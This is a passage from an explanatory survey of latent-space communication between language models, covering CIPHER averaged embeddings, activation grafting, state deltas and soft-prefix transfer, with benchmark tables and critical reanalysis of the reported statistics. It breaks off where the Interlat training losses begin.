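# Latent-space communication between language models: activation grafting, KV-cache fusion and hidden-state transfer compared

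## What one language model can pass to another

Latent-space communication is the exchange of internal numerical states between language models instead of text. A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Developers often combine several models in one system, where one plans, another criticizes and another answers. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* notes in its lay summary that most of these multi-agent systems still have the models write text to one another. Since 2023 researchers have built alternatives in which one model passes some of its internal states to another.

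### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed series of layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every entry in the vocabulary. The length of that vector is the model's width, *d*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a width of 4,096. If each word in the input "The cat sat" is one token, the model would start with three vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

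Each layer turns these three vectors into three new ones of the same width. A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector for one token after a given layer.

Information moves between tokens through attention. Within a layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. For "sat", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of "The", "cat" and "sat", and converts the three scores into weights that sum to one. If the weights come out as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the attention output for "sat" is one tenth of the value of "The", plus seven tenths of the value of "cat", plus two tenths of its own. For token *i* in general:

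$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer adds the result to the vector for "sat", then applies a small feed-forward network and adds its output too. A real layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads.

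The sum covers only tokens up to *i*. The hidden states of "cat" are therefore the same whether "sat" or "slept" comes next.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for "on", 0.2 for "down" and the rest spread over the other entries. The software then samples one token. If it draws "on", the text doesn't show that "down" was a candidate. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in hidden states, describes this step as the point where the model discards whatever the state represented beyond the chosen word. The model writing the text loses only part of this information, because it can still use the keys and values from earlier layers, but a second model that receives the text gets only the word.

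### Prefill, decoding and the states that each one leaves

A transformer runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes its whole input in parallel, here all three tokens of "The cat sat". In decoding, it generates one token at a time. After producing "on", for example, it computes hidden states for that token layer by layer and samples the next one. The keys and values of earlier tokens no longer change, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) defines this cache as a pair of matrices per layer, one for keys and one for values, with a row for every token so far.

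*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field (Liu, 2026), points out that prefill produces hidden states and cache entries for every input token at once, while each decoding step produces hidden states only for the newest token and adds to the cache. The model keeps the cache to process later tokens, but hidden states are short-lived, so a method that uses them has to record them as they are computed.

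The hidden state from which the model samples "on" is at the position of "sat", one token earlier, so it is easy to be off by one. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the transmitted states as the last-layer hidden states immediately before each token of the message.

In what follows, the sender is the model whose internal state goes to another model, and the receiver is the model that takes in this state and produces the answer. A latent message is any internal state that passes between them without becoming text. Most methods send one of these:

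- One hidden state, a single vector from one layer and one token. The receiver combines it with a hidden state of its own or puts it in that state's place, an operation known as a graft.
- A sequence of hidden states, usually one for each token of a message. The receiver takes them in as a soft prefix, that is, as vectors placed before its input as if they were word embeddings.
- A KV cache, with keys and values from many tokens and usually all layers. The receiver's attention can draw on it much as if the receiver had read the sender's text.

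### Cooperation through text

The usual point of comparison is multi-agent debate, introduced by Du, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer the same question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers in its prompt, with a request to update its own, and the exchange repeats for a set number of rounds.

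In one example, two copies of a model count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one copy sets up the algebra wrongly and answers 225, while the other finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. After reading the second solution, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but still miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. In the next round, it answers 595.

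With three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds, debate raised accuracy on six-number arithmetic expressions from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%. A majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work reached only 69.0%, so reading the other answers helped. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, debate's lead over voting was smaller, at 85.0% to 81.0%, and each figure has an error margin of more than three points. Debate requires only the ability to send text to a model and get text back.

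Communicating in text takes a lot of computation. The sender needs *M* decoding steps to write a message of *M* tokens, and the receiver must then process *M* more tokens of input. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, also argue that when models debate and all of them are unsure, nothing guarantees that reading one another's guesses will bring them closer to the truth. Text pipelines can even lower accuracy. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, tested a chain of four agents (planner, critic, refiner and judge) on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The chain raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B from 47.7% to 65.3% but lowered that of the much larger Qwen3-32B from 86.0% to 77.0%.

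### CIPHER: sending an average of words

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, kept the debate format and removed the sampling step. Their method, CIPHER, multiplies every embedding in the vocabulary by the probability that the model gives to that word, and sends the sum:

$$\overline{\mathrm{emb}}=\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\cdot \mathrm{emb}_i$$

where *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the embeddings have two coordinates. The table gives the probabilities for a model that hesitates between "nine" and "six", and for one that is nearly certain.

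| Word | Embedding | Hesitant model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| six | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| ten | (−1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector sent by CIPHER | | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.85, 0.00) |

If both models write their most probable word, both write "nine", and the receiver looks up the same embedding, (1, 0), each time. With CIPHER, the two models send different vectors, and the less certain model's vector is closer to the embedding of "six" than the other model's is. The temperature setting controls how far the probabilities spread. Near zero, CIPHER sends the embedding of "nine". At a temperature of 2, the less certain model's probabilities flatten to about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, and its vector becomes roughly (0.24, 0.19).

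The sender also feeds each averaged vector back to itself as its next input. It stops when the embedding nearest to the new vector is that of the end-of-text token, or when it reaches a length limit. The other debater receives the whole series of vectors, placed after the embeddings of its own prompt. After the last round, a nearest-neighbor search turns the vectors back into words, and the answer comes from the debater with the lower temperature.

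Pham and colleagues compared CIPHER with text debate and with a majority vote over five answers. These are their accuracies, in percent, for two copies of LLaMA2-70B over three rounds:

| Method | GSM8K | High-school math | Psychology | Formal logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 60.0 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 46.0 | 79.5 |
| Majority of five | 64.3 | 41.3 | 74.0 | 44.4 | 79.7 |
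| Text debate | 64.8 | 39.4 | 74.2 | 49.2 | 81.1 |
| CIPHER | 66.0 | 41.5 | 75.0 | 52.4 | 85.0 |

CIPHER scores highest in every column, but some of its leads are small. On GSM8K, its 1.2-point lead amounts to two or three of the 200 questions, and text debate's score varied by 2.4 points between runs. The gains in formal logic and arithmetic are more solid. The absolute scores are now dated, since Peng and colleagues measured 82.4% on GSM8K for a single Qwen3-4B, which has about a seventeenth of the parameters.

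In an ablation, Pham and colleagues used averaged vectors only where the model was uncertain, and the most probable word everywhere else. Accuracy stayed close to that of full CIPHER, but dropped sharply when they did the reverse. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from the uncertain positions, since the average is almost the embedding of one word when the model is confident.

CIPHER requires the models to share a vocabulary, but not an embedding table. In a debate between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, each message was an average of the receiver's token embeddings, weighted by the sender's probabilities, so it was in an embedding space the receiver could use. On arithmetic, LLaMA2-70B reached a final accuracy of 74.5% with CIPHER, compared with 72.0% with text, and LLaMA-65B reached 62.5%, compared with 60.5%.

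Ramesh and Li raise two objections to CIPHER. It saves no computation, because it sends as many vectors as text would have tokens. It also still loses a lot of information, because it keeps only the model's probabilities for the next word. Even those probabilities are not fully preserved, since a real vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has coordinates, and different sets of probabilities can therefore give the same average embedding.

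### How much does text lose?

Researchers who argue for sending more than CIPHER does usually start by counting bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. Zhu and colleagues, who count a token as 15 bits, calculate that a hidden state takes up about 2,700 times as many bits as a token, and much of the literature on latent communication has since repeated that figure.

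There are better reasons behind the slogan. Du, Wang and colleagues argue that a written plan exposes a single line of thought, drops the alternatives, and spends many of its tokens on grammatical coherence. Ramesh and Li point to experiments with probes, which are small classifiers that predict facts from hidden states. Probes do best from around the middle layers and get worse toward the end, which suggests that the last layers drop facts about the input that are of no use for the next word. *KV-PRM* (2026) gives the argument a formal shape with the data processing inequality from information theory. If the model produces text *x* from its cache *H*, then for any quantity *Y* that a receiver might want to know,

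$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ I(x;Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Text cannot reveal more about *Y* than the cache it came from. The inequality leaves open whether the difference is large or close to zero.

The number of bits is a poor guide to that difference, partly because it compares one vector with one token, and messages usually contain many tokens. A 64-token message can carry at most about 1,100 bits, and it takes around 2,400 tokens to match the raw size of the 2,560-number state.

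The more serious problem is that a hidden state is a function of the tokens the model has read. If the sender has read 20 tokens, its state can take no more distinct values than there are 20-token texts, which caps its information at about 340 bits however many numbers it contains. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts never give the same final hidden state at the last token. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The state therefore identifies the whole prompt, as a copy of the prompt would. A receiver that is the same model and has the same text can compute the state itself, so a transfer only saves it time. For this reason, Ramesh and Li used pairs of different models in their reasoning tests, where both models see the same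 question. A transfer can give the receiver new information when the sender has read something the receiver has not, and *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) found that a relayed cache is useful in this case.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from one input vector. They placed an adjustable vector before the input of a frozen model, whose weights stay unchanged, and tuned the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector with at least 99% accuracy. The model can predict much of an English text unaided, so the vector supplied only part of the information. Its contribution, measured as the reduction in the model's uncertainty, was about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the 65,536 bits that 4,096 sixteen-bit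 numbers can hold. For random words the limit was 792 tokens, and the vector contributed a similar amount, about 4,500 bits.

Those vectors were optimized separately for each text. Trained compressors, which have to produce a vector in a single pass, can compress only about ten tokens into each vector without loss, according to Kuratov and colleagues. Ordinary hidden states are not optimized for transmission at all. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states at token positions 1 to 1,024 and found that within each layer it rises with the length of the text, then levels off.

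A more careful count replaces a vector's raw size with two unknowns, the effective number of coordinates (*d*_eff) and the number of levels that each can take (*B*). *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of *m* latent vectors as *m* · *d*_eff · log₂ *B* bits, compared with *n* log₂ |V| bits for *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|. A vector needs only nine effective coordinates with four levels each to hold 18 bits, which is more than a token can carry from any vocabulary smaller than 262,144. But the paper notes that the information usable in practice depends on how well the encoder writes the vectors and how well the receiving model reads them.

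Text also carries less information per token than it could in theory. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studied a memory containing between 110 and 281 bits, which 7 to 17 tokens could hold in principle. The most compact natural-language version that a model could read reliably took about 20 tokens for each component of the memory's content. Whether a latent message works better than text therefore has to be tested, and the result depends on the pair of models at least as much as on the number of bits.

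### What sender and receiver must have in common

A raw transfer copies numbers from one model into another, so the models' dimensions must match. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers cannot be copied directly into a model whose hidden states have 5,120. A KV cache is harder to transfer because it contains separate matrices for each layer and attention head, so both models need the same number of layers and the same arrangement of heads. Two copies of one model meet these conditions automatically, and *KVMARK* (2026) explains that cache-passing systems exploit this.

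The tokenizer matters when a method matches words or positions. CIPHER requires the models to share a vocabulary, unlike grafting a single hidden state. If one tokenizer splits a sentence into nine tokens and another splits it into eleven, the fifth cache entry of one model may not correspond to the fifth of the other.

Position mismatches cause errors even between identical models. Many transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its token's position in the text. If the sender computed a key at position 5 and the receiver treats it as position 205, the attention scores will be wrong unless the software corrects the angle.

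A model may be unable to use another model's state even when the dimensions match. Two models with the same width but different training can represent the same fact along different directions, and Liu warns that even fine-tuned versions of one model have spaces that are close but not identical. The mismatch also exists inside a single model. A last-layer hidden state and an input embedding have the same number of dimensions, but Peng and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B the hidden state's norm is about 140 times larger on average. The model's first layer was also trained only on input embeddings. Some methods correct for such differences with a formula, while others train an adapter, a small network that converts the sender's state into a form the receiver can use.

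Finally, whoever runs the system needs the weights of both models, or at least software that exposes their internals. The operator has to interrupt the sender's computation at a chosen layer to read a hidden state, then resume the receiver's computation with altered values to deliver it. A text-only interface allows neither step, a limitation that Ramesh and Li acknowledge for their own method. Text-based debate works with any commercial chatbot. Research on latent messages grew rapidly only after capable models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral could be downloaded with their weights.

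## Grafting a single activation into another model

The smallest latent message is one vector. Ramesh and Li take it from one layer of the sender and insert it at one layer of the receiver, without training either model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The sender reads its prompt but runs only its first *k* layers. The software keeps the last token's hidden state, *a*.
2. The receiver reads its own prompt and pauses after layer *j*. Its last token's hidden state is *b*.
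3. The software combines the two vectors and puts the result in place of *b*. The receiver's other tokens keep their hidden states.
4. The receiver runs its remaining layers and writes its answer as usual.

There are three ways to combine the vectors:

$$f(a,b)=a+b\ \text{(sum)},\qquad f(a,b)=\tfrac12(a+b)\ \text{(mean)},\qquad f(a,b)=a\ \text{(replacement)}$$

If *a* is (3, 1) and *b* is (1, 3), the sum is (4, 4), the mean is (2, 2), and replacing *b* with *a* gives (3, 1).

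The last token can attend to every token before it, so its hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. In the receiver, the layers above *j* compute keys and values from the new vector and store them in the KV cache, where every later token of the answer can attend to them. The states of the receiver's earlier tokens don't change, so it still has access to its question.

The formulas assume that both models have the same width. Llama-3.2-3B is 3,072 wide and Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096, so when the smaller model sends, the method lines up the ends of the two vectors. The receiver keeps its first 1,024 numbers, and the sender's 3,072 numbers overwrite the rest. It is surprising that this works, since nothing in training makes the first coordinate of one model correspond to the 1,025th of the other. Ramesh and Li suggest that it works because changing a single token's activation does little damage,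 or because different models learn similar representations.

An optional linear map, *W*, translates between the two models' coordinates. Both models read the same *N* sentences, and training adjusts *W* to predict the receiver's last-token state $z^{(i)}$ from the sender's state $y^{(i)}$:

$$\min_W\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z^{(i)}-W y^{(i)}\right\rVert^2$$

The graft then uses *Wa* instead of *a*. *W* was trained on 3,072 sentences of general web text, so each pair of models needs only one map for all tasks. That is a small sample for fitting *W*, which has 3,072 weights per output coordinate.

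### Two games in which the receiver lacks a fact

In the first tests, the sender and receiver are copies of one model with different prompts. In Countries, the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, the sender reads short news items about three companies and the receiver has to choose one to invest in. Countries has 100 questions and Tip Sheets has 70. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

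| Method | Countries, 3B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0 | 38.6 | 2.0 | 54.3 |
| Text message | 69.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 85.7 |
| Graft, sum | 34.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 85.7 |
| Graft, mean | 36.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 92.9 |
| Graft, replacement | 78.0 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 95.7 |
| One model with both prompts | 84.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |

With replacement, the 8B model answers 83% of the Countries questions, close to the 86% it reaches when it reads both prompts itself. It answers six more of the 100 questions correctly than it does with text. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 83% score, 82.7 to 83.1, is far too narrow. The usual interval for 83 correct answers out of 100 is about 74% to 89%.

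The choice of layers also favors the graft. Ramesh and Li measured accuracy on these two games for all 900 combinations of *k* and *j* from 1 to 30, found that *k* = *j* = 26 was roughly the best, and reported the games' results at that setting. Some of the graft's lead over text may therefore come from picking the best of many attempts. The later benchmarks used the same layers without a new search, so this selection does not inflate those results.

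Replacement probably beats the other two operations because it gives the receiver's upper layers a vector like those they normally receive. When both models are the same, *a* is a state that the receiver could have produced itself. The sum is about twice as long as a normal state, and neither the sum nor the mean is likely to resemble one. Since the mean has the same direction as the sum and half its length, comparing them isolates the effect of length. For the 3B model on Tip Sheets, the two score 50% and 80%, a difference due to length. On Countries they score 34% and 36%, so the main problem there seems to be mixing two unrelated states.

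When two copies of a model read the same prompt, *a* equals *b* at any given layer, so replacement changes nothing. Ramesh and Li therefore have the sender write a full answer with random sampling, then graft the state of that answer's last token. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, this matched or beat text debate on five of seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, the receiver scored 60%, the same as without help, while debate reached 70%. Writing a whole answer first also removes much of the saving in compute.

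### Seven benchmarks, and what the scores can support

In the main reasoning tests, both models read the same question, and Llama-3.2-3B sends an activation to Llama-3.1-8B, which answers. In the text baseline, the same models debate for two rounds. Each benchmark has 100 questions, and the scores are percentages. A language model judges the answers on Biographies, a benchmark of facts about computer scientists.

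| Benchmark | 3B alone | 8B alone | Text debate | Graft | Graft with *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 79.4 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 58 | 60 | 75 | 64 | 66 |
| High-school psychology | 30 | 65 | 83 | 85 | 70 |
| Formal logic | 16 | 42 | 37 | 47 | 35 |
| College biology | 11 | 50 | 71 | 78 | 79 |
| Professional law | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Public relations | 26 | 53 | 63 | 74 | 63 |

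The improvement of up to 27.0% over text reported in the abstract is a relative gain on formal logic, where the score rose from 37 to 47 correct answers out of 100. With samples of that size, a ten-question difference could be due to chance. The paper gives an error of ±0.1 for both scores, but the standard error of each should be about five percentage points.

Text debate beats the graft on GSM8K, 75% to 64%, and a third round of debate raises its score to 79%. On Biographies, the graft beats debate by 4.4 points, but debate scores lower there than the 8B model alone, which the graft beats by 0.7 points.

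Grafting has a smaller advantage over debate on the full MMLU benchmark, a collection of 57 multiple-choice exams. The main text reports that grafting outperforms debate on 48 of them, but the scores in the appendix show 35 wins, 13 ties and nine losses, with an average of 62.7% for grafting and 60.7% for debate. Five of the nine losses are in mathematics, statistics, physics and chemistry, which fits the GSM8K result. In subjects that need calculation, a written solution seems to help the receiver more than one vector does.

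Some of the single-model scores are too low to measure knowledge. The MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, yet the 3B model scores 0% on professional law and 11% on college biology, and the 8B model scores 20% on law. Most likely, the scoring program did not recognize the form of many answers. If so, the graft may have raised scores partly by changing how the receiver writes. In four of the six question-and-answer samples in the paper's appendix, the grafted model works through numbered steps, which neither model does in its own samples.

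One of those samples also makes it doubtful that the sender passes on its reasoning. In it, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not come. Each bag costs $2. Working alone, the sender and the receiver both subtract the absent guests and then multiply by 0.75 again, which gives nine bags instead of 12. With the graft, the receiver correctly answers $24. Ramesh and Li ran no mismatched-message control, so they can't tell whether a vector from an unrelated question would have helped as much.

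The learned map *W* raises four of the seven scores and lowers the other three. Training it on GSM8K's training set raised accuracy on that benchmark to 78%, but the method then loses the advantage of needing no task data.

Across six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, grafting beat debate on Biographies every time, but in two pairs the receiver scored lower than it did alone. Gemma-2-9B fell from 94.6% to 88.1% with a state from Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 83.0% to 73.0% with a state from Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

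### How much computation a graft saves

Ramesh and Li put the cost of grafting at less than a quarter of the cost of text. They start with the number of arithmetic operations in one pass over *P* tokens:

$$c(P)=4PVD+L\,(8PDKH+4P^2KH+3HP^2+4PDF)$$

Here *V* is the vocabulary size, *D* the width, *L* the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads, *K* the length of a key and *F* the width of the feed-forward network. For a message of *M* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, the two costs are approximately

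$$C_{\text{text}}=M\,c(P)+T\,c(P+M),\qquad C_{\text{graft}}=c_k(P)+T\,c(P)$$

where $c_k$ covers only the sender's first *k* layers. The cost of combining the two vectors is negligible.

In these formulas, the model reprocesses its whole input for every token it writes. With a KV cache, it processes only the newest token, which reduces both totals sharply, but the total for text falls more.

Take a prompt of 100 tokens for each model, a message of 100 and an answer of 50, with a graft at layer 26 of 32. For short inputs, the cost is roughly proportional to the number of tokens that pass through the model:

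| Work | Without a KV cache | With a KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Text: sender reads and writes | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Text: receiver reads and answers | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 200 + 50 = 250 |
| **Text, total** | **20,000** | **450** |
| Graft: sender runs 26 of 32 layers | 0.81 × 100 = 81 | 81 |
| Graft: receiver reads and answers | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| **Graft, total** | **5,081** | **231** |
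| Graft as a share of text | 25% | 51% |

With caching, the share for any lengths is approximately

$$\frac{(1+k/L)\,P+T}{2P+2M+T}$$

The saving therefore depends mostly on how long the text message would have been. If the sender would have written 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the graft uses about 10% as much compute as text. If the message stays at 100 tokens but the answer grows to 500, the graft uses 76% as much, because the receiver has to write the answer with either method. A two-round debate uses more compute than the single message in this example, because the two models write a total of four answers.

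### Later tests of grafting

The most direct attempt to reproduce the game results, in *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025), failed. The paper used grafting as a baseline for its own method, which shares selected layers of a KV cache. It introduced new versions of Countries and Tip Sheets, with 200 and 500 questions, and scored answers by word overlap from 0 to 1. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, replacement scored 0.00 on Countries, the same as no communication. Communicating in text scored 0.58, and a single model given both prompts scored 0.62. On Tip Sheets, replacement raised the score from 0.05 to 0.36, but text reached 0.87. Across nine pairs of models, replacement never scored above 0.01 on Countries.

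Shi and colleagues blame the loss of the receiver's last-token state. In a separate test, they zeroed the hidden states of individual tokens at different layers and found that the last token matters most in later layers. Ramesh and Li had assumed that the receiver could do without this state because its earlier tokens hold most of what it needs. By layer 26 of 32, however, the last token's state has largely become a prediction of the next word. A receiver that gets the sender's state at this point may continue the sender's sentence instead of answering the question.

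This could explain a score of zero, but not the original experiment's 83%. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, and the description of the re-implementation does not specify a layer. The high scores on the games remain unreplicated until someone runs both versions side by side.

Replacement has worked in a more controlled setting. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B the same passage, but blanked out the answer in the receiver's version. They then overwrote the receiver's hidden states at the blank with the sender's states for the missing words. With this replacement at layer 12, the receiver answered 56.7% of 120 questions correctly, compared with 20.0% without the sender's states and 74.2% when it read the full passage. Putting the receiver's own states back instead left the score at 20.0%.

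With the full passage, the receiver answers 89 of the 120 questions (74.2%). With the graft, it answers 66 of those 89 (also 74.2%). Deng and colleagues describe the two results as level, but the percentages have different denominators. Adding the sender's states to the receiver's instead of replacing them reached only 43.8% on the second measure, though that test mixed states from three senders. Deng and colleagues also point out that they gave the method the correct position and layer, which a working system would have to find. The transfer failed completely when the sender was a GPT-Neo model.

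Mapping one model's hidden states closely onto another's does not guarantee that a graft will work. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from Pythia-160M's hidden states to Pythia-410M's. The mapped states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own, where 1 means the same direction. Yet replacing the receiver's states with the mapped ones cut its accuracy from 8.8% to 0.3% on 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

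Part of the problem was that the translated vectors were too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own states. Rescaling them raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Adding a small amount of the translated state gave 9.3%, which is indistinguishable from the accuracy with no message. This experiment replaced states along the whole prompt, a more drastic change than grafting at one token. The models were also too weak for the task to reveal much benefit from a message, and a text message did not help either.

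Trained translation can do better. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model's upper layers continue from another model's translated state. The combined model chose the same next token as the receiver would have chosen alone in 72–88% of cases, 7.5 to 27.2 points more often than the two original models agreed with each other. This shows that the receiver can run on a translated state, but both models had read the same text, so the test does not show that the receiver learned anything new. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a statistically significant effect on the final output for only one pair, Qwen2-0.5B sending to Phi-3-mini, and the effect was modest.

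### State deltas: adding to a text message

Tang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, send extra information along with the text message. The sender and receiver must be copies of the same model. In the paper's illustration, the sender is working out 20 × 4 + 6 − 3 and has written "8". For the next digit, it gives "6" a probability of 0.69 and the correct digit, "3", a probability of 0.30, then samples "6". With text alone, the receiver sees only "86" and can't tell that the sender was unsure.

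While the sender writes, the software records its hidden states at one or more chosen layers. For each token of the message, it subtracts the state at the previous token from the state at the current one. The result is the state delta:

$$s_i^{\,l}=h_{A,i}^{\,l}-h_{A,i-1}^{\,l}$$

Here $h_{A,i}^{\,l}$ is the sender's state for token *i* after layer *l*, and the series starts from the last token of the sender's prompt. The receiver then reads the same text. When it reaches token *i*, the software adds the delta to the receiver's own state at that layer:

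$$h_{B,i}^{\,l\,\prime}=h_{B,i}^{\,l}+s_i^{\,l}$$

Suppose the sender's state is (2, 5) at "8" and (3, 1) at "6". Subtracting the first from the second gives a delta of (1, −4) for "6". If the receiver's own state at "6" is (4, 6), adding the delta changes it to (5, 2), which the next layer takes as input.

The sender's states also reflect its role, its instructions and any private documents, which could confuse the receiver. Subtraction removes what neighboring states have in common, including much of this background. It would also remove useful information that stays constant through the message, such as an overall plan. Deltas still worked better than raw states in all eight of Tang and colleagues' comparisons. On formal logic with Qwen2.5-7B, deltas scored 52.0%, text alone 47.6% and raw states 46.2%.

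The layers were chosen more carefully than in the grafting games. Tang and colleagues tried each layer separately on 300 questions from a dataset they did not use again. They settled on layer 22 for Qwen2.5-7B, layers 17 and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 21, 23 and 33 for Qwen2.5-14B. Changing every layer lowered accuracy for all three models, although Liu's survey describes the method as using all layers.

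In the first of the two main experimental setups, two agents each hold three of six retrieved documents and question each other to find an answer. In the second, two agents debate a problem that both can see, over three rounds. Each cell below gives the percentage score for text alone, then for text with state deltas.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split documents: Quasar-T | 30.5 / 31.5 | 28.5 / 30.5 | 37.2 / 37.2 |
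| Split documents: ComplexWebQuestions | 31.2 / 31.7 | 32.5 / 35.2 | 37.5 / 38.2 |
| Split documents: StrategyQA | 44.3 / 45.5 | 49.7 / 54.8 | 67.3 / 68.2 |
| Debate: GSM8K | 90.6 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 84.5 | 93.1 / 93.4 |
| Debate: abstract algebra | 45.8 / 51.7 | 28.3 / 30.2 | 71.0 / 75.3 |
| Debate: college mathematics | 36.2 / 44.3 | 22.7 / 24.2 | 63.5 / 69.5 |
| Debate: formal logic | 47.6 / 52.0 | 38.9 / 42.2 | 60.9 / 65.7 |

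State deltas never score below text here, which is better evidence than any single gain. Most of the gains with split documents are small, at one to three questions out of 300 for both Qwen models. The larger gains come from the three MMLU exams, which have only 100 to 126 questions each. For Llama-3.1-8B on college mathematics, the paper gives 24.2% for state deltas in its main results and 29.7% in its ablation, a difference larger than most of the gains in the table.

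The largest gain in the paper, 17.3%, is again relative. It comes from a third setup, in which up to seven agents take turns searching for evidence and reasoning about it. On StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.7% with text, 32.7% with CIPHER and 38.3% with state deltas, a gain of 5.7 points over the better baseline. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give about 50%. All three systems score below that because a run counts as a failure if no agent gives a properly formatted answer within seven turns. State deltas may have helped the agents finish in time as much as they helped them reason.

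Unlike a graft, this method saves no computation, because the sender still writes the whole message and the receiver still reads it. It also transfers more data. With two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits per number, each token comes with about 16 kilobytes of deltas, so a 200-token message needs about 3.3 megabytes.

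## Sending a sequence of hidden states as a prefix

A grafted vector comes from a single token. To pass on a whole message, other methods send a hidden state for every token as a soft prefix:

1. The sender writes its message as usual. At each decoding step, the software saves the last-layer hidden state from which the model samples the next token, so a message of *L* tokens gives *L* vectors.
2. A formula or a trained adapter converts the vectors so that they resemble the receiver's input embeddings.
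3. The software inserts the converted vectors before the embeddings of the receiver's prompt, or at a marked place inside it.
4. The receiver runs prefill over the combined sequence and then writes its answer.

The software doesn't have to interrupt the receiver between layers, and the receiver can attend to each vector separately. But the basic procedure saves little computation because, like CIPHER, it sends as many vectors as the text has tokens.

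Without the conversion, the vectors have the wrong length and direction. Peng and colleagues, who measured the 140-fold difference in length in Qwen3-4B, argue that such long vectors would dominate the receiver's attention scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 normalizes every vector before it computes queries and keys. A more likely problem is that each layer adds its output to the vector, and an addition of ordinary size barely changes a vector 140 times too long. The direction is wrong because an input embedding represents the current token, while training shapes the last-layer state to predict the next one. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* feeds last-layer states back into the same model and corrects their direction with a matrix computed from the model's input and output embeddings.

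### Interlat: training the receiver to read hidden states

Du and colleagues presented their method, Interlat, at the ACL conference in July 2026. The sender writes a plan for a task, and the receiver carries the task out. An adapter first processes the plan's hidden states, using a self-attention layer with eight heads, a normalization step and a projection that rescales the vectors. The software then inserts the processed states between two marker tokens, at the point where the receiver's prompt introduces a step-by-step plan. Training updates both the adapter and the receiver's own weights.

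Training minimizes a sum of three losses:

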